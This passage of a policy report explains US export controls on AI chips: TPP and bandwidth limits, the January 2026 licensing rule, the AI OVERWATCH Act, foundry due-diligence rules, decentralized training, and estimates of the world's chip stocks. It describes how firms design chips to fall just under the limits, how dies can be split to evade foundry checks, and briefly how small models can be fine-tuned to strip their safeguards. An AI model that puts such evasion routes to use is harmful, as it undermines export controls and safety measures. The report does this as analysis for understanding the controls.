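Each of these chips shows the same weakness of fixed limits. Once BIS publishes a limit, designers know exactly how much performance they can offer, and they improve whatever the rule leaves out. The limits still had an effect. A Chinese developer using H20s needed nearly seven times as many chips as an American developer using H100s to reach the same peak training speed.

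### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The licensing terms came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has

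- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS seems to have set both limits just above an existing product. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800. Blackwell chips exceed both limits, and applications to sell them to China still face a presumption of denial. Even so, the change was large, because the H200 scores nearly seven times as much as the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling freely nine months earlier.

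Memory bandwidth here means the combined speed of all connections between the processor and its memory chips, including ordinary memory as well as HBM, so a company can't get round the test by moving some of the memory outside the package. The applicant must also report the chip's link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, but the rule sets no limits on these.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau. Nvidia's advanced chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States to qualify. An independent laboratory there must also test a sample.

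Sales of a chip model to China may not exceed 50% of its American sales. The cap is expressed in units shipped in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the regulation itself, but the result is the same because the comparison covers a single model. The count starts on the day the model first shipped to American customers, so a chip that has sold well for two years starts with a large allowance. A chip made only for China would have no allowance, so the cap discourages companies from designing another H20 for this route.

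If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could apply to sell 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. That equals the TPP of about 56,500 Rubin GPUs, less than a month of Nvidia's shipments at the rate of 72,000 a month reported in December. The allowance would add a lot to China's computing power, though it would be modest by the standards of the newest American data centres.

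BIS had already tried using TPP as a unit of quantity. A January 2025 rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP each through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before the quotas took effect.

An applicant under the 2026 rule must also certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must give BIS a list of remote users located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not give the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence unless BIS agrees. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications, but an unauthorised transfer of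 weights would be hard to detect from outside the data centre.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more licence applications a year. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of the H200 for customers in China, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and didn't know whether China would allow the imports. Those statements cover only the first six weeks, so they can't be used to predict shipments later in the year.

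### The AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS made the January change without asking for public comment, as the law allows, and could loosen or tighten the limits again the same way. Several members of Congress want to write the limits into law. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, on 30 April with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill sorts chips into two tiers. A "covered" chip would need a licence for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" chip. A chip falls into a tier if it reaches any one of the limits in that tier's column.

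| Test | Covered | Restricted, whatever the launch date | Restricted, if first marketed after 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP alone | 4,800 | 21,000 | 4,800 |
| TPP and performance density | 2,400 and 1.6, or 1,600 and 3.2 | 1,600 and 21 | 2,400 and 1.6, or 1,600 and 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 | none | none |
| Link bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,100 | none | none |
| Memory and link bandwidth combined (GB/s) | 1,700 | none | none |

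The bill also covers chips that BIS already lists under 3A090 and similar products, and it exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

Under these tests the H20 would be covered because of its memory alone. The H200 and the MI325X would also be covered, while Blackwell and Rubin would be restricted. The density limit of 21 seems designed to separate the H200's generation from Blackwell. A chip made from one of the two dies in a GB200 GPU would score about 20,000, below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth would be well within the January rule's limit. But with a die of roughly 800 square millimetres, its density would be about 25, compared with 19.4 for the H200.

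For new products, the two tiers have nearly the same TPP and density limits. If Nvidia launched an exact copy of the H200 under a new name in 2027, BIS would have to refuse it a licence, though it could still approve the H200 itself. The main new chips that could still get a licence are those covered only by the bandwidth tests, such as a successor to the H20. This would remove most of the incentive to design a chip for China around a threshold, but it would give companies a reason to keep an old chip in production and to argue that a revised version is the same product. The bill doesn't define "first marketed for sale", so an H200 with different memory could cause a dispute over whether it is a new product.

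Even for covered chips, licences would be hard to get under S. 4456. BIS would have to send each application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in summer. It would also have to certify that the buyer doesn't support the military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities of a country of concern, and that the sale wouldn't reduce the American lead in installed computing power. All existing licences would end, and BIS would have to refuse every new application until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The bill sets no deadline for that strategy, so the department could prolong the freeze by not finishing it.

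The limits would stay fixed for at least two years after the strategy arrived. BIS could then change them by notice, after consulting the committees and winning a majority vote among the agencies that review export licences. The formula for TPP would be the one in force on 1 January 2026.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill, is one of the few large laws that Congress passes every year, so members often attach other measures to it. The AI OVERWATCH Act entered the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). A negotiated text appeared on 8 December under the title *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

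It had not become law as of 9 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it.

The negotiated version looks milder than S. 4456. According to a summary from Banks's office in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), it would extend the ban on the most advanced chips for at least 18 months, while the one in S. 4456 has no end date. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the ban would cover Blackwell.

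For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that sales won't reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions closely follow the January rule. S. 4456 would require broader certifications about national security and the American lead, which would be harder for an official to sign. The summary keeps the requirements for individual licences and a national strategy, but does not mention ending existing licences or freezing new ones.

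Neither the summary nor the press reports give TPP or bandwidth limits for the negotiated text, so the lower limits for new chips may have changed. Those limits matter most to companies planning products for China.

The same bill contains the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips after sale, and the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire also said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would address a large gap, because limits on chip exports do not cover chips that a Chinese company rents in another country.

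### How well the score works

An exporter and an official with the same datasheet should calculate the same TPP in a minute or two, whereas an estimate of training computation depends on the developer's own records. A company would take a considerable risk by understating a chip's speed, because a laboratory can measure whether the chip exceeds the stated figure.

The score's most serious omission is memory, as the H20 showed. Adding a limit on memory bandwidth only partly fixes this, because the January rule and S. 4456 set very different limits. The January rule's limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second allows far more bandwidth than the H20 has, while S. 4456's limit of 1,400 is about a third of the H20's bandwidth.

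Even the stricter test applies to one chip at a time. A new chip with a TPP of 1,590, memory bandwidth of 1,390 gigabytes per second and link bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second would fall just below every numerical limit in S. 4456. Ten of these chips would match the H200's TPP and have nearly three times its memory bandwidth. They would cost more to build, house and connect than one H200, and running a model too large for a single chip would require sending data over slow links. But an operator running many small models might accept the extra cost, so the bandwidth tests make large-scale inference more expensive without ruling it out.

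Fixed limits also become outdated quickly. In 2022, BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the A100's score of 4,992, and the Rubin scores 28 times as much as the A100. A fixed limit suits the aim of keeping China a growing distance behind, because the gap widens automatically as American chips improve. It is less suited to restricting only the most powerful chips, because it soon covers ordinary products and Chinese manufacturers may surpass it. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 12,800, more than five times the H20's and about four fifths of the H200's.

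### Industry's objections and the replies

Nvidia argues that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. On this view, lost sales reduce funding for American research, and Chinese developers who stop using Nvidia's software will write for Huawei's chips and later export the results. The 2026 rule similarly describes easier licensing as necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI.

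Supporters of the controls reply that China is short of chips because it can't manufacture enough of them. If Huawei sells everything it can make, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without taking a sale from Huawei. This argument depends on keeping chipmaking equipment out of China, which helps explain why Congress paired the chip limits with the MATCH Act. The Ascend 910C's high TPP doesn't refute the argument, because TPP measures the performance of a single chip, not how many Huawei can produce.

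In 2025 China's regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and then told some of them to stop buying the RTX 6000D. This is evidence against the idea that American sales would persuade China to give up on domestic chips. It also suggests that looser American rules might lead to fewer sales than supporters of the controls fear.

The second dispute is about whether exports leave American customers short of chips. The Gain AI Act, an earlier proposal from Banks, would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China. Nvidia said it already served its American customers and called the shortage an imaginary problem. It led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the measure from last year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). WBIW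 reports that the January rule then adopted the proposal's main principles, as the promises about orders and factory capacity show. If Nvidia is right that exports don't delay American orders, it should have little trouble keeping those promises.

Companies also object to how often the rules change. A chip takes years to design, but Nvidia lost the H20's market overnight. A statute would give firms more certainty than a rule that BIS can rewrite without notice, but S. 4456 would cancel licences that companies had already obtained. In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave such measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Support for the bills grew in early December, after senators from both parties questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

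Banks describes the contest with China as an arms race that depends on advanced chips, a view that leaves little room for commercial compromise. Yet S. 4456 leaves open the central factual question of whether China would reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. The bill's strategy would have to answer that question and estimate how capable China's AI would be if it had to rely on domestic chips made with domestic equipment.

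## Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Most AI accelerators, by number, are in phones and laptops, and US export limits cover almost none of them. They are too weak and too poorly connected to train a large model. Gaming cards are a harder case, because the fastest ones score as high as some controlled data-centre chips. Any of these devices can run a trained model that fits in its memory.

### Laptop NPUs against the limit

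Microsoft's *Minimum system requirements* for its Copilot+ laptops include an NPU of at least 40 TOPS and 16 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits, a 40-TOPS NPU has a TPP of 40 × 8 = 320, a fifteenth of BIS's limit of 4,800. Morales (2026) reports in *Microsoft quietly drops Copilot+ branding from its new laptops after two years* that the latest laptops still meet the requirements but no longer carry the Copilot+ name.

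Qualcomm's *New Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme and Snapdragon X2 Elite* (2025) advertises an NPU with 80 TOPS, which gives a TPP of 640. Laptops with this NPU were on sale in 2026. heise online's *Snapdragon X2* put AMD's laptop NPUs at 50 to 55 TOPS and Intel's best at 40 to 48, and described the two companies' 2026 chips as unlikely to pass 80 TOPS.

| Hardware | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
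|---|---|---|---|
| Typical laptop with a 40-TOPS NPU | 320 | 16, shared | about 135 |
| Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme | 640 | varies, shared | 228 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 6,704 | 32 | 1,792 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Rubin GPU | 140,000 | 288 | 19,200 |

The laptop scores count only the NPU, while an official TPP would also include the processor's graphics and CPU cores. Official TPPs for laptop chips are hard to find because the chips are so far below the limit. The export sheet AMD (2026) publishes for its Ryzen processors gives only Adjusted Peak Performance, an older score based on 64-bit arithmetic, to which an NPU adds nothing.

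An H200 has 49 times the TPP of the 40-TOPS NPU and 36 times the memory bandwidth. The gap in connection speed is far wider. An H200 can send data to neighbouring chips at 450 gigabytes per second, 60,000 times as fast as a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second.

### A year's worth of NPUs

Taken together, small devices have an enormous peak rate. As a rough guess, suppose that manufacturers sell 100 million laptops and a billion phones with NPUs in a year, averaging 40 and 20 TOPS:

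100 million × 40 trillion + 1 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^22 operations per second

That equals the 8-bit peak of about 12 million H100s. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated the world's stock of Nvidia, Google and Amazon accelerators at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the total would still be large.

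Nobody could use these devices as one data centre, mainly because of the links. In ordinary training, all the machines exchange corrections to the weights after every step. Epoch AI works out how long this would take over home connections for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, at 32 bits per correction:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

The 2 is there because each machine both sends and receives. With about 235,000 steps, the run would last 5,000 years.

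Memory also limits training. The master weights and running averages used in training take 12 bytes per weight, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes could train at most 1.3 billion weights by itself, with nothing else in memory. A laptop that draws 30 watts empties a 60-watt-hour battery in two hours, and phones slow down when they get hot. Manufacturers also design these NPUs for inference. Their software typically converts a finished network to short numbers and compiles it, without supporting the backward pass that training requires.

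### Training across the internet

Researchers have nevertheless trained models on scattered machines, by sending far less data. In Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, the largest such run so far, each participant trained separately for 30 steps and then shared the net change in its weights. From every 4,096 values, the program sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position:

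(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each exchange was therefore 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit exchange. Exchanges were also 30 times less frequent, so total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. The program kept track of what it left out and added it to later rounds. Participants spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a different method, used to train the model Pluralis-8B. They split the layers among machines, so no contributor had to hold the whole model. Passing one text from one group of layers to the next would normally mean sending 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds at 200 megabits per second. They designed the network so that 1% of that data was enough to reconstruct the rest. Machines holding copies of the same layers averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, which required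 1/400 of the traffic of averaging all the weights at every step.

| Model | Weights | Operations | Machines | Cut in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14, with 112 H100s in all | about 400 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | about 4,400 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 contributors over 40 days, about 60 at a time | 100 times between layers, 400 between copies |

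None of these runs used NPUs. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B ran on data-centre GPUs. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports a smaller run, which trained a model with 2 billion weights on 16 separate L40S data-centre cards. Pluralis, the company behind Pluralis-8B, wanted consumer hardware, and 55% of the contributed machines had RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards. But it required at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and accepted only certain GPU models.

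Few of its contributors can have been using an ordinary gaming PC, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 703 megabits per second. Pluralis also ran the first and last groups of layers on its own machines, which supplied about 30% of the computing power. It kept four more machines in each of the groups in between. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of peak computing power as a cluster of H100s.

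Models trained over the internet have improved. Consilience, an earlier one with 40 billion weights, scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is about what guessing would give. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of the 10^25 operations that trigger the EU's systemic-risk duties, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, then one of the largest models. At the pace of the Pluralis run, reaching the EU threshold would take about 36 years.

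The gap has been closing, though. Epoch AI found that the computation used in training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier models. To show how far this could go, it cites Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run at that rate would perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. But Folding@home gives each volunteer a separate task, whereas training gets less efficient as more machines join. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as many operations for the same result. It doubts that such projects will gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

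Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because much of the work is inference. A machine downloads the current model, writes many answers and sends back the text. More than 800 machines took part in training INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model with 32 billion weights. The machines writing answers used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. Since reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the improvement in frontier models, volunteers' hardware may matter here first. Gaming cards could do the work, but most laptops couldn't, because INTELLECT-2 takes up 18 gigabytes even at 4.5 bits per weight.

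Kryś and colleagues warn about community training with no central point of control. The Pluralis run did have a central server, which checked each machine's hardware and software, admitted 208 of the 612 applicants and could shut out a participant by refusing to renew its credentials. A regulator would have known whom to contact. But Pluralis has published its code, and another group could use it to run a server from a country that doesn't regulate such training.

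### Gaming cards and the data-centre exemption

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285, above the 4,800 limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts a chip if the maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. A gaming chip that meets both conditions is also exempt from the density tests. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its purpose, but the seller may avoid a full licence application by using Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), an exception BIS created in its October 2023 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). To use NAC for China, the seller notifies BIS 25 days before shipping, and BIS either lets the sale go ahead or requires a licence.

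Nvidia preferred to get below the limit. It stopped selling the RTX 4090 in China and replaced it with the RTX 4090D, which has about a tenth of the matrix engines switched off:

588.4 × 8 ≈ 4,707

That score is 2% below the limit. The card's performance density is about 7.7, so BIS would control the same chip if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Nvidia did the same with the RTX 5090, reducing its score from 6,704 to 4,750 for the RTX 5090D. In August 2025 it released a second version with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under the 1,400 limit that it also designed the RTX 6000D to meet.

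The exemption thus depends partly on how a card is marketed, and an official can infer little from that about what a buyer will do with it. The L40S, a data-centre card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, and Pluralis used the two side by side. Workshops in China have also refitted RTX 4090s with 48 gigabytes of memory for use in servers.

Gaming cards are still a poor substitute for data-centre chips in large training runs. An RTX 4090 exchanges data with other cards at about 32 gigabytes per second in each direction, a fourteenth of the H200's speed. Slow links hardly matter for inference with models that fit on one card. Removing the exemption would make BIS responsible for millions of retail sales, so a limit on the fastest cards is probably as much as it can enforce.

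### CPUs with matrix engines

The limits also apply to some CPUs, apparently by accident, since BIS did not name CPUs among the chips it meant to control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs seemed to need at least a notification under NAC before export to China. Three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence. Designers have been adding matrix engines to CPUs because running a model on the CPU avoids moving data to a separate accelerator and makes programming easier.

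A CPU's score can depend on which clock speed the exporter uses. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores, each of which can perform 2,048 8-bit operations per tick. At 2.9 billion ticks per second, its top speed with all cores busy:

64 × 2,048 × 2.9 billion ≈ 380 trillion operations per second

380 × 8 ≈ 3,040

The chip has roughly 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. At its higher clock speed, its performance density is about 2, so it is controlled. At its base speed of 1.9 GHz, its total processing performance (TPP) is about 1,990 and its performance density is 1.3, so it meets none of the criteria for control. BIS's notes specify the highest theoretical rate, which favours using the higher speed, but CSET found that BIS had not told CPU makers which speed to use.

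According to CSET, exempting CPUs from the controls would give China more hardware for inference and free its scarcer AI chips for training. But keeping the controls could push Chinese buyers towards domestic CPUs and away from Intel, which got 27% of its 2023 revenue from China. Intel could also switch off the matrix engines in CPUs for the Chinese market, much as Nvidia did with its gaming cards.

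### Running open models at home

Small devices matter most for inference. Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* lists image creation, camera effects and small language models as uses for a laptop NPU. *Snapdragon X2 shows where Microsoft's Windows 11 AI strategy is heading* (Huculak, 2026) describes local processing as a growing part of Windows.

Four-bit weights make it practical to run language models on laptops and gaming cards. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so a laptop that reads 135 gigabytes per second from memory can generate at most 30 tokens per second. A model with 30 billion weights takes up 17 gigabytes and fits on an RTX 4090, which can generate up to 60 tokens per second. This is slightly more than an H100 can generate for a single user with the same model in BF16.

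These models can be quite capable. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI rated it as similar on common benchmarks to o3-mini, which it had launched as a cloud service six months earlier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model offline, and rules about large clusters don't apply. A gaming card is also enough to fine-tune a small model, for instance to remove its safeguards. Governments can still regulate the developer before release, because training the model took a cluster.

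Most people still can't run the largest open models at home. DeepSeek-V3 would take up about 380 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight, which would fill the memory of 16 RTX 4090s. One card can also serve only one person or a few. Running 100,000 copies of a model at once takes thousands of cards or a data centre, and a government is much more likely to notice either.

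## Identifying and counting AI chips at the factory

Powerful accelerators are easiest to count before they are sold, because one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all of them, while their owners are spread around the world. Identifying them among the other chips on the production line is harder, because US export limits depend on a chip's performance, which the manufacturer often doesn't know.

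### From design to server

| Step | Leading companies | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | New designs and the orders placed for them |
| Foundry | TSMC | Wafers, die sizes, manufacturing process |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks and who bought them |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Finished accelerators, transistors per package |
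| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Serial numbers, racks, customers |

Nvidia accounted for 65.5% of the computing power that the five largest suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Some designers share the work. For example, Broadcom turns Google's plan for a TPU into a detailed layout and orders the chips from TSMC.

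TSMC makes nearly all cutting-edge AI chips, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by the Taipei Times (2026). It prints many copies of a chip design, called dies, on each wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. About 63 whole dies the size of the H100's (814 square millimetres) fit on a wafer. If 80% of them work, a wafer yields about 50 chips, and a million chips take about 20,000 wafers. An inspector with the foundry's wafer records could therefore estimate fairly well how many chips of a known design it had made. The main uncertainty would be the share of dies that work.

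SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the HBM produced outside China, and SK hynix had more than half of the market in 2025. HBM is a useful sign of an AI accelerator because few other products need it. An H200 has six stacks, so a company that buys six million stacks could be planning to make a million similar chips.

The packaging company mounts the memory stacks and the processor on a common base. This is the first point at which anyone can count finished accelerators. Companies do almost all of this packaging for advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The chips then go to many server makers, which know the serial numbers and the next buyer but not always the final one.

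### What a foundry can't see

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries struggle to apply the agency's performance limits. A foundry receives a design file, essentially a set of shapes to print on the silicon, from which it is difficult to work out the chip's performance. Some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the file. If another company does the packaging, it can combine several modest dies into a product that exceeds the limit. Customers who want to get round the controls also have a reason to lie.

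Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a chip can exceed the performance limit with fewer transistors, and a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion and have it combined with others elsewhere.

By then Huawei had obtained a large number of dies from TSMC, which had officially stopped supplying it in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. The dies had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, later estimated that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. BIS put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, the same month it issued the new rule for foundries.

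That rule reverses the burden of proof. BIS presumes that a logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip if the foundry made it on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry always knows which process it used. The foundry or the packaging company then needs a licence to export the chip, unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

1. The designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorised".
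2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes (a group that includes China), and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without HBM, the limit is 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
3. An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

Nobody has to count actual transistors. For each die in the package, the company calculates

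approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

and adds up the results. A designer can't lower the figure by claiming to have left part of the die empty. On a process that fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly TSMC's 7-nanometre generation, a package reaches 30 billion with 333 square millimetres of silicon. A single Ascend 910B die, at about 665 square millimetres, would count as 60 billion.

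The presumption covers many harmless products, such as Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors. BIS dealt with this by approving 33 designers at the start, including Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, and 24 packaging companies. Until 13 April 2026, other designers from Taiwan and a list of mostly allied countries counted as authorised if they had no parent company in an embargoed country and agreed to supply information about themselves. Since then, under the rule as published, they must also have applied for approval, and their authorised status ends 180 days after the application.

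For authorised designers, the foundry has to send BIS a quarterly report with product names, model numbers and quantities sold. It also has to fill in a vetting form, with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether the customer seems to be overpaying. The quarterly reports are close to an official count of AI chips, but they leave out the approved designers and therefore most of the world's accelerators. BIS wanted to catch other companies like Sophgo, and Nvidia's sales figures are of little use for that. A government that wanted a full count could require the same reports for every designer, and few foundries would have to file them.

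### Controls on memory

A stock of processor dies is of limited use for AI without HBM. In December 2024 BIS began to require licences for exports of HBM to China, including HBM from South Korean factories that use American technology. The test is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area, and the limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, the type in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 120 square millimetres:

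819 ÷ 120 ≈ 6.8

Every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded the limit. HBM stacks already mounted beside a processor are subject to the processor's limits instead, so a buyer could try to import weak chips with HBM attached and salvage the memory.

BIS also restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China's advanced memory factories. In January 2025 it found that its technical definition of these factories had missed some, and widened the definition. It now includes factories making memory with cells smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, with more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or with more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die, a type of connection that HBM's stacked dies need.

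### Testing before export

The January 2026 rule adds a physical check for H200-class chips going to China. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and HBM capacity are no higher than the licence application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. No company from China or another embargoed country may control it. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and any exporter using that laboratory then loses access to the easier licensing route until the exporter finds another one.

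The laboratory chooses a representative sample from each batch to test, and the rule sets no minimum sample size. If every chip in a batch were too fast, testing one would reveal the problem. If only one chip in 100 were too fast, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time.

TPP is the hardest of the four figures to confirm, because timing a matrix multiplication gives less than the theoretical peak. A laboratory would also have to establish how many multipliers are active and how fast the clock can run, and check that the buyer can't switch disabled circuits back on.

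Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that anyone can enforce the other licence conditions once the chips are in China, where a shell company can hide the real user. They also note that sending the chips through an American laboratory lets the United States collect its 25% tariff. The tests do address one real risk, that an exporter might ship a better chip than it declared, but Nvidia has little reason to do this with a product as well known as the H200.

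### Estimates of the world's stock

No government publishes a count of AI chips. The most detailed public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. For Nvidia, it divides each quarter's revenue from AI computing among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. The price alone introduces a good deal of error, since the estimate for the H100 and H200 in 2024 ranges from $25,000 to $32,000. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue, and for Huawei it combines other analysts' figures.

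Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90% confidence intervals, most with an upper end about twice the lower. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures and least confident in the Amazon figures.

Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good check on Epoch AI's model. The company's chief executive said that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation and 3 million of the Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million for the H100's generation, 8% above Nvidia's figure, and 2.54 million for Blackwell, 15% below.

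Voronoi lists these shipments for the last quarter of 2025, in the same unit:

| Maker | H100-equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's stock of AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. The total is now clearly higher, since Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. The computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

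Customs records make it possible to estimate each country's share of AI chips, because so many of the chips are shipped from Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. In the first half of 2026 the American share was 78%, according to 何. China's share is 18% when measured by number of chips, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the world average. A treaty or quota based on the number of chips would therefore treat the two countries very differently from one based on performance.

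Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google alone owning about a quarter, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the data doesn't show where a company keeps its chips or who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own hardly any of the hardware they depend on.

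These estimates are accurate enough to show which countries and companies have the most computing power, but not whether a particular company has hidden 50,000 chips, because that number is far smaller than the margin of error.

### A registry of chips

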